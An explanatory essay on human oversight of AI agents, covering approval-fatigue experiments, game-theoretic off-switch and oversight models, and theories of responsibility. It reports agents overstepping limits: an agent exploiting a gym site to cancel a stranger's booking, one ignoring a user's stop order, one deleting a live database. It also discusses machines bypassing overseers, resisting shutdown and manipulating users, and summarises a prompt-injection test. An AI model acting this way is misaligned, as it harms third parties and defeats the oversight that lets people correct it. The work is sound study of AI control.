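Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so a user could easily wait and read the result. Among the longest 0.1 per cent, the length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong, and the vigilance research suggests that those who try will do it badly.

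The data from customers' software show a similar difference. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool uses on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample of almost a million. Some of these may have been tests, which the researchers could not always distinguish from real work.

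### How well people judge approval requests

Newer figures suggest that the approvals were a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August and updated in October, reports that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this does not prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to say no when asked about the overall approach. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that bypassed permission checks.

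An experiment gives better evidence than the approval rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which would not run, and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate automated check decides whether each action may proceed. The following breakdown is based on the totals Anthropic reported.

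| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

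These results change the calculation for asking. Take the earlier values, and suppose that a user approves every wanted action but rejects only 13.6 per cent of unwanted ones. When the agent is 75 per cent sure, asking is worth:

0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.864 × 30 − 2 ≈ −1

Acting and doing nothing are each worth 0 at that point, so asking is now the worst option. With these values, asking would not be the best choice at any probability unless the user rejected more than about 27 per cent of unwanted actions. A request for approval can therefore take up the user's time and give the appearance of control while giving the user almost no protection.

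The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the experiment may underestimate how carefully people protect their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but been useless. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from the vigilance research.

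Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

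In auto mode, a second automated system decides whether an action can proceed without the user's approval, much as the Chicago exchange's software could pause other trading programs. If this check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The user can still interrupt at any time, but actions that the check classifies as safe run without waiting for approval. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, extending auto mode beyond programming.

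Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention. The experiment gives little reason to expect a person who has already clicked through 50 routine requests to review the next one carefully.

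Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose managing human approval in a component separate from the agent's workflow. An agent that lost an instruction would then be less likely to lose the approval requirement too. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that those actions are safe to automate. The approval data point to a problem with this second idea. A system that learned from users' clicks could treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of safety, and this evidence would become more misleading as the system sent more requests.

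### Personal agents and other people

The personal agents of late 2026 give users better ways to intervene than Yue had. OpenClaw's September release, *v2026.9.2* (2026), lets users of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model correct work in progress on supported connections without waiting for the model to finish its response. It also resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart, which is convenient if a computer crashes. But if a user restarts the computer to stop an agent, the agent might continue unless the software can distinguish an accidental interruption from a deliberate one.

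Attackers can also try to take over the decision by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. If the attack succeeds, the user has set the goal and the agent carries out the action, but an outsider has chosen it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review was 5.83 per cent. The testers used their own browser connection rather than either company's, so the results do not measure the full protection of the finished products.

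In other cases the agent helps its user by harming someone else. In August 2026 Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user into a class at an Australian gym. It had found that the booking website did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third.

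Horvitz's rule would not prevent this, because it counts only the value to the user. For a user who just wanted a place in the class, the action was a small success. The customer who lost the place could neither approve nor stop the action, and asking the user for approval would not necessarily have protected that customer, since the user stood to benefit. The gym's website could have prevented the cancellation by checking permissions, just as Replit could protect live data by restricting access.

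Outsiders may not know whether a person or an agent made a decision that affected them. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting program, rejected a code contribution from an account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent. The account then published an article attacking him. Shambaugh had to ask its unknown owner to come forward, and the owner later did so anonymously. Willison thought an agent could have published the article by itself, but noted that a person could just as easily have told it to. Shambaugh could not tell from the article whether the agent or its owner had decided to publish it.

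## Game models of when an AI system should defer to a person

Horvitz's rule helps an agent decide when a question is worth the interruption, but it assumes the agent will accept the answer. Computer scientists and philosophers have since used game theory to study machines that could ignore the answer or prevent the person from giving one. A game here is a mathematical description of a situation in which the result depends on every party's choices. Most of these models contain one person, one machine and one proposed action. They leave out most of what happens in a real car or inbox, but researchers can use them to calculate when deferring to the person is the machine's best choice.

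### The off-switch game

A machine cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so almost any fixed goal can give it a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes a machine that aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

The machine moves first, and the person gets a choice only if the machine waits. The person knows U, the value of the proposed action to them, while the machine has only a probability distribution over U.

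| Machine | Person | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | Has no choice | U |
| Switches itself off | Has no choice | 0 |
| Waits | Allows the action | U |
| Waits | Switches the machine off | 0 |

Acting at once covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the switch. A machine that waits makes the person a gate.

A person who chooses rationally allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The result of waiting is therefore the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). If E stands for the average over everything the machine considers possible, the three options are worth:

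acting = E[U]

switching off = 0

waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average, which is the value of waiting, is at least as high as the value of acting or of switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

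acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching off = 0

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person would prevent the bad outcome. This advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At 99 per cent confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

This argument holds only if the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning were as likely to disable the machine before a good action as before a bad one, waiting to see whether it struck would never be the best option. The machine has a reason to leave its switch alone only because the person pressing it is evidence that the machine's planned action is bad.

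### When the person makes mistakes

People do give wrong answers, as the Waymo agent in Austin did. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so it is better than waiting once e exceeds 0.4. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1.

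When the stakes are equal on both sides, the same calculation implies that the machine should defer only to people who err less often than it would. If the machine puts the probability that the action is good at p, and p is at least one half, its chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − p. Waiting is therefore better than acting only if the person's error rate e is less than 1 − p. A machine that is 99 per cent sure the action is good should bypass anyone who errs more than once in 100 decisions.

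The person's control therefore depends on the machine's estimates of its own reliability and the person's. If the machine overestimates e, the person's error rate, it will bypass a competent person even though it follows the rule correctly. The person decides only when the machine waits, and the machine chooses whether to wait. By contrast, the read-only copy of live data at Replit restricts the agent whatever the agent calculates.

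The kind of mistake also matters. In the example, the advantage of waiting over acting is:

4 × (share of bad actions the person stops) − 6 × (share of good actions the person stops)

Someone who approves everything stops neither good nor bad actions, so waiting for approval is exactly as good as acting. If the person stopped only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, waiting would gain at most about 0.5. An AI system gains little from asking such people, but it has no reason to bypass them unless asking has a drawback. It does have a reason to bypass people who stop many good actions.

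Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more flexible model of error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake:

P(person allows the action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time and one worth +1 about 45 per cent of the time. The model conveniently assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that people can also be careless when an action is obviously dangerous.

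Some people should not be able to switch off an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge whether it is doing it.

A designer could make a machine defer more by making it less sure of people's wishes than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A machine has less reason to accept being switched off if it is too certain and expects the person to be irrational, but if it is too uncertain, it refers so many decisions to the person that it is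 of little help.

### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers a single decision, while *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a long series of them. At each step, an already trained AI system proposes an action, and a separate layer of software chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask" (involve a person). At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the software asks and the person oversees.

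In the main version, both parties receive the same payoff. They lose a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, and a small amount for each request and each act of oversight. The table uses the penalties from Overman and Bayati's first experiment, 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 for each request or act of oversight. The table covers one step and assumes that oversight always produces a safe action.

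| Machine | Person | Does the proposed action go ahead? | Payoff if it is unsafe | Payoff if it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | Trusts | Yes | −50 | 0 |
| Plays | Oversees | Yes | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Asks | Trusts | Yes | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Asks | Oversees | Only if the person leaves it unchanged | −0.2 | −0.2 |

When the machine plays, meaning it acts without asking, the person can neither block the action beforehand nor stop it, even if they have chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to represent situations where forcing the machine to stop would be impossible or impractical. Safety then depends on whether the machine asks before acting.

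The main theorem is that giving the machine more autonomy cannot harm the person if two assumptions hold. The first is that the game has a "potential", a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as either party's long-run payoff when that party alone changes its behaviour. The second, called the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the part of the person's payoff outside the potential does not fall when the machine stops asking and plays instead.

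Now suppose that the machine switches from asking to playing in one situation while the person's behaviour stays the same:

change in the machine's payoff = change in the potential

change in the person's payoff = change in the potential + change in the rest

If the switch does not lower the machine's payoff, the potential does not fall. By the second assumption, the rest of the person's payoff does not fall either, so the person cannot be worse off. Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two parties identical payoffs, but the theorem is then obvious, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as a specification for designers. The hardest part of meeting it is writing a payoff that includes everything the person cares about.

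The theorem also does not rule out unsafe outcomes. If the person trusts, the machine gets −50 by playing and −50.1 by asking. The person gains the same 0.1 when the machine plays, as the theorem requires, but the unsafe action goes ahead either way. Play and trust is a stable combination because neither party can improve the result alone, since preventing the unsafe action requires the machine to ask and the person to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe combination with the least possible oversight exists if any safe combination does, but this does not guarantee that training will reach it.

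In their first experiment, training did reach one. They taught a simulated agent to cross a grid of 10 by 12 squares, then added lava in three places on its usual route without retraining it. The simulated overseer did not know the way and could only substitute a random safe move. The agent and the overseer learned their choices separately. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the agent's rate of entering lava fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the two parties ended up intervening in about 28 per cent of steps.

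The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks for AI agents, with two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model playing the machine and the person. In one task, a user asks the agent to let party guests in through a smart lock from 8 p.m., without saying which emails count as invitations or when access should end. The expected payoff in this task is −32 for always going ahead, about −18 for always asking and overseeing, and about +21 for asking only about those two details. On tasks held back from training, the machine asked at about 99 per cent of the risky steps and 4 per cent of the safe ones, and the simulated person oversaw at similar rates.

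The language models learned when to ask for oversight, but the experiment did not test whether a human would have caught the mistakes. No humans took part, and oversight at a risky step always led to a safe result.

The theorem has a weaker version for parties whose payoffs differ slightly. If each party's private costs or benefits are at most κ per step, and γ is the weight given to the next step relative to the present one, the person can lose at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ) when the machine gains from playing. Overman and Bayati repeated the grid experiment with private costs of up to 0.5. With a γ of 0.99, as in the original grid, the limit is 4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 200, four times the penalty for entering lava. The agents again learned to avoid the lava completely, although the limit was too loose to guarantee that they would.

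### Information that only one side has

In the off-switch game, the person has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that a machine serving a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking.

In one example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the AI system knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

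| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person must decide knowing the version but not the type of code. They should refuse on the old version, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new version, where it is worth +2, for an average payoff of 1. The machine does better by running old code at once and asking only about new code. The person then knows that every request is about new code and can answer it correctly, so the average payoff rises to 1.75.

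Telling the person which code it is would be better still. They would then run it only when the versions matched, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. Giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the machine defer less often. A designer who looked only at how often the machine deferred could therefore choose a system that serves the person worse.

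Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combines private information with the choices in the Oversight Game. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, and its sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to fail. The operator cannot see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. To her, the move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not:

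0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

She therefore expects the move to be worthwhile and would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. Since asking costs 100 and would change nothing, the robot does not ask, and the load will probably fall. Neither party is irrational or hostile, and the operator has a working stop command, but the harm occurs because she would learn nothing from a request. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a request would warn her and she would stop the move.

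This result gives a reason beyond fatigue to limit approval requests. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to treat the next one as a warning. Tong argues that requests should be credible signals, or at least rare enough to be informative. An operator could also learn from accidents that this robot's fast moves are dangerous, but only after some loads had fallen.

### Wrong models and false certainty

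A machine can also defer too little because it misunderstands what people want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers its owner's preferences from a series of orders. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the owner always gives the best order. If the owner sometimes errs, a robot that acts on its estimate of the owner's preferences does better on average than one that always obeys.

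This result assumes that the robot's model of the owner is right. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model lacked some of the features the owner cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, if a delivery robot's model included speed and energy but not noise, an order to take a longer route around a hospital would look like a mistake, because no combination of preferences in the model could explain it. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually outperformed one that always followed orders.

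Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot should obey unconditionally at first and check how many of the orders it would have followed based on its own model. If it would have rejected many of them, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, ten orders were enough for this check to improve results when the model lacked relevant features, without worsening them when no features were missing. The simulated owners had simple preferences and a regular pattern of mistakes, so the trial might need to be much longer with real people. The check would also miss any omission that did not affect the early orders.

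Learning creates another difficulty, because it reduces the uncertainty that gives the robot a reason to defer. In the simulations, the robot obeyed fewer and fewer orders, until it followed only those it would have chosen anyway. The owner loses nothing by the robot's own measure if its estimate is correct, but can no longer correct the robot by giving an order if it has become certain of something false. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, with people of limited rationality, a machine will not leave its off switch alone unless it is uncertain.

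Uncertainty may still not be enough to make a machine defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons. The machine might not value learning, or it might value it but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The derivation above rules out both by assuming that the machine uses the answer and that the answer reveals whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. The person's answer is the only source of information in their game. If the machine had other sources, it might disable its switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

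Designers can respond to a machine's false certainty by keeping its stated confidence in line with its record. They can also make it err towards obedience while its model is unproven, as Milli and colleagues recommend for the near term. Neither measure helps if nobody can tell that the machine's confidence is misplaced, so there is a strong case for some limits that do not depend on its estimates.

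### Slow, inattentive and manipulated people

In the off-switch game, waiting takes no time and loses no value. If a delay reduces the value of waiting by c, waiting for a perfectly rational person in the earlier example is worth 6 − c, and acting is better once c exceeds 4. In emergency braking, the loss from delay can be as great as the harm from the crash, so the model supports Inagaki and Sheridan's case for letting the car brake. However, it also gives a machine that overestimates c a reason to bypass people who had enough time.

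The models discussed so far mostly treat deference as something the machine chooses because it is useful. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) instead define conditions under which a person controls whether the machine shuts down. They call a machine "shutdown instructable" if it meets three of them.

| Condition | Definition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | The machine, with any other agents it has created, shuts down whenever the person requests it | The machine carries on, or another agent carries on for it |
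| Vigilance | The person requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing would be worse on average | The person is distracted, or the machine has misled them |
| Caution | Shutting down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level | The machine has made itself indispensable, so nobody dares stop it |

The conditions distinguish failures that can look alike. In Tempe, Vasquez was not vigilant, but the car would have obeyed at once. Yue's email agent disobeyed when she told it to stop. A system running an electricity network could obey a vigilant operator and still fail the third condition if cutting it off suddenly would cause a blackout.

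In this account, the machine is partly responsible for vigilance, because it can influence what the person decides. Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the user does not want to leave, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one. They also describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instructions, works out what the user really wants and does that, even if the instruction was the opposite. This chatbot stops exactly when it should, so an observer who looked only at when it stopped would find no fault. But it would fail a user who came to care about being obeyed.

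This case shows why Carey and Everitt distinguish control from good results. Their test is whether the machine would still serve a person who changed their mind. They prove that a machine that is obedient and ensures the person's vigilance passes for every change of mind that leaves the person vigilant, and that no other machine does. A machine that only guesses correctly when to stop does not always pass.

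A shutdown-instructable machine is guaranteed to benefit the person on average, but not to avoid every serious accident. Tong's warehouse operator counts as vigilant when she lets the robot continue, because the move is worth +49 given what she knows. The conditions also do not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that a machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still let it continue.

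Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues its task only in ways that satisfy the three conditions. They acknowledge that it is difficult to apply because vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true preferences. A designer who could write those preferences down could have the machine follow them directly and would have much less need of an off switch. They suggest approximations, such as training the machine to explain its plans, using tools that detect lying, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. None of these provides the guarantees in their proofs, which require the person to be vigilant without exception.

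*The Shutdown Problem*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. More patient agents will give up more. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that a machine neither block a shutdown the person wants nor cause one the person does not want. The second requirement matters because a machine that stops for no reason can also take a decision away from its user.

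### People who disagree

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left games with a second person to future work. Adding one changes the argument. Suppose an action is worth +10 to Ana and −6 to Ben, the machine wants to maximise the total, and Ben has the off switch. Ben is perfectly rational and presses it, but this reveals only that the action is bad for him, which the machine already knew. Acting is worth 4 in total and letting Ben decide is worth 0, so the machine has a reason to bypass him even though he has made no mistake.

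If Ana had the switch instead, the machine would wait for her, and Ben would bear the loss. The game gives no way to decide which of them should have the switch, or whether a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by a democratic process may be better than control by individual users, who sometimes make harmful requests, but they accept that a democratic process could make such requests too.

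Overman and Bayati expect their guarantee to extend to many people and machines if the larger game also has a potential, but they have not proved this. In the case of the agent that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list, the same argument would protect the stranger only if the part of their payoff outside the potential does not fall when the agent acts without asking. That condition may well be false in a dispute over a single place in a class.

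## Proposals and laws for assigning oversight

The game models show when a machine should defer to a person, but not who that person should be. An organisation has to choose an overseer, and after an accident the people harmed will want to know who must answer for it. Philosophers have questioned whether there is always such a person.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for the results if a machine works as its manual describes, because the manual lets the operator predict what it will do. If the machine doesn't work as described, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. In both cases, people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts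 and can choose freely between alternatives.

Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning. In one example, a vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses this data to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable learning method and implemented it correctly, but the vehicle relied on pictures it had collected after landing. Neither could have predicted the decision, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

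Better engineering would not remove the problem, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. People may also be unable to supervise the machine, because it has better information than they do or acts too fast. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or face a growing class of harms for which nobody is responsible.

This argument infers a lack of control too quickly from one unpredictable act. Replit could have predicted that an agent with permission to change live data would sometimes damage it, even though it could not have predicted that its agent would delete Jason Lemkin's database on a particular day. It later removed that permission. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate point,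 when it is the main one in most of the cases examined so far. The decisive faults at Uber and Knight Capital also lay largely in rules that people had written, rather than in anything the machines had learned.

Control also has several parts, which different people can hold. Nyholm (2022) lists five in *A new control problem*: a thing behaves as a person wishes, and that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene in it, and can change or stop it. In Tempe, Uber's engineers understood the braking rules and could change them, while Rafaela Vasquez could watch the road and intervene. Neither had complete control, but each had enough to bear some responsibility.

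### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, many people are usually responsible in the sense of being answerable. They are obliged to explain and justify their conduct to others, which differs from deserving blame. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault.

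In the main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver takes every reasonable care but runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but would wrong the parents further by telling them that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that people who fail to do what they had reason to do should still do the next best thing. Someone who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, and did not, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver failed to keep the child safe, so the next best thing is to tell the parents what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

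In an AI version, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for all of it, because adding a second contributor does not make the first less answerable. This is compatible with the percentages in the Miami verdict against Tesla, because the jury was dividing damages, and a company liable for a third of them can still owe a full explanation.

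Kiener acknowledges that abundance creates a dilemma, because victims cannot realistically question every engineer, tester, manager, regulator and user who contributed, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The causal condition is also difficult to apply to oversight. Kiener sets aside the problems that omissions raise, yet most failures of oversight are omissions. Vasquez, for example, did not look up, and Uber's supervisors did not review her recordings. The condition also gives an odd result for backups. If Dan's settings make a car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would otherwise have done the same, Kiener holds only Dan answerable. Carol avoids being answerable just because Dan's settings took effect first, although anyone investigating the crash would also want to hear about the backup.

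People who believe in a responsibility gap can also object that an explanation is a poor substitute for someone to blame. Kiener replies that an inquiry may still find fault, and then blame can be appropriate. If it finds none, he says, the objectors need to show what blame would add. This challenge is fair for accidents nobody could have foreseen, but it is less convincing when an injured person needs money for treatment, which an explanation does not provide.

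The NTSB's investigation in Tempe resembled what Kiener describes. It obtained an account of Uber's braking rules without deciding who was liable, and Uber changed those rules. But the NTSB is a public agency and had access to the car's data, and no such agency would investigate for a person whose software agent had deleted some emails.

Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame for a particular unforeseeable act, and Kiener can still be right that several people owe an explanation for it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. *Uncovering the gap* reduces it to one of two older problems. One is "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that none stands out, and the other is whether a group can be responsible as a group.

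### Meaningful human control

Another approach, "meaningful human control", is to design systems so that somebody always has enough control to be responsible. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapons. Governments have not agreed on a definition, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

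In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons, as the mercury level in a thermometer varies with temperature but not humidity. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reason had been different. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand its capabilities, its possible effects and their own moral responsibility for those effects. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules does not meet this condition.

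Neither condition requires a person to approve or watch each action. Automatic emergency braking acts too fast for a driver to correct, but it could satisfy both conditions if it responds to real dangers and its engineers understand its limits. A system in which a person approves every request without reading it might satisfy neither.

The reasons a system should track can be immediate or longer-term. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a dual-mode car, which either a person or software can drive, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example. The car might respond perfectly to each immediate reason, such as a gap in traffic or a pedestrian stepping out, and still conflict with the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. At Key Largo, the car similarly responded to George McGee's use of the accelerator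 but not to his obvious longer-term wish to arrive unharmed.

The theory leaves open whose reasons count. A passenger who is late for a flight may want the car to go faster, while a cyclist on the same road wants it to slow down. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. But many such reasons apply to everybody. If a car brakes because hitting a pedestrian would be bad, it is tracking a reason that the driver, the engineer and any passer-by all share. Tracking therefore cannot show which of them was in control or should be responsible.

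Baum and colleagues answer that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. A professor has a duty to supervise particular students, and a system that responds to this duty is tracking the professor's reasons and nobody else's. This works when one person with a clear role delegates a task, and Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the theory to such cases. It would not settle whose reasons the system was tracking in Tempe, where the operator, the engineers and the managers all had roles that required them to protect pedestrians. It also does not determine how much weight the professor's system should give to people outside those roles.

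Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest making the choice explicit before a system goes into use. They would consult the people the system affects, then extend its operational design domain to cover what it ought to do as well as what it can do. They accept that moral disagreement would blur the domain's boundaries.

They also ask that people making a decision know they are responsible for its effects, and that investigators be able to trace any outcome of the system's actions back to the human decisions behind it. The SEC could trace Knight Capital's loss back to a change made in 2005, but nobody appears to have considered the danger at the time.

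Tracing identifies somebody who understands the system, but that person could be a junior engineer with no power to change it, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also require that responsibility not exceed authority or ability.

### The secretary agent

In September 2026, Baum and colleagues set out the most detailed recent proposal, "anticipatory" oversight for software agents, which moves the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that manages email for the head of a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining minor requests and passing on anything that needs her attention.

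If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having the agent. If she only read a weekly summary, she could miss a harmful pattern. Suppose the agent declines meetings when her diary is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so most refusals fall on them, and she would object to that.

Baum and colleagues propose that she write what they call a normative agenda. The examples in the last column of this table are invented.

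| Part of the agenda | What it sets | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve and what comes first | Student supervision takes priority over media requests |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Do not send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | Values to apply where the rules give no answer | Students often cannot give much notice |
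| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a decision back | Ask before declining the same student twice |

The agenda includes reasons and their exceptions, because new facts can defeat a reason that normally holds. For instance, the agent may decline an unsolicited request from a journalist, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. The software needs to preserve these reasons and exceptions, keep a record that she can compare with the agenda, and apply her changes reliably. After each period of work, she inspects the record, finds what she had left out, and revises the agenda.

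The locus of control for an ordinary email therefore lies with the agent, while she controls the conditions under which it acts. An escalation trigger requires her approval for the few decisions she has picked out in advance. If escalations are rare, this could avoid the fatigue that made Anthropic's testers approve most of the dangerous commands.

At 30 items an hour around the clock, the agent would handle 5,040 a week. Inspecting each for ten seconds would still take her 14 hours, so she would have to rely on samples and totals. A count of refusals by type of sender would reveal the problem with the students, but only if somebody had thought to group the senders that way.

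### Answering without fault

Suppose the agent leaks a confidential draft through a kind of exchange that nobody could have foreseen, although the agenda was sound and she had inspected the records carefully. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that she has nothing to answer for, because the leak does not reflect her judgement and she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. She therefore owes an answer to the colleague whose draft leaked. She can justify what she did, or admit a mistake and offer an excuse. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.

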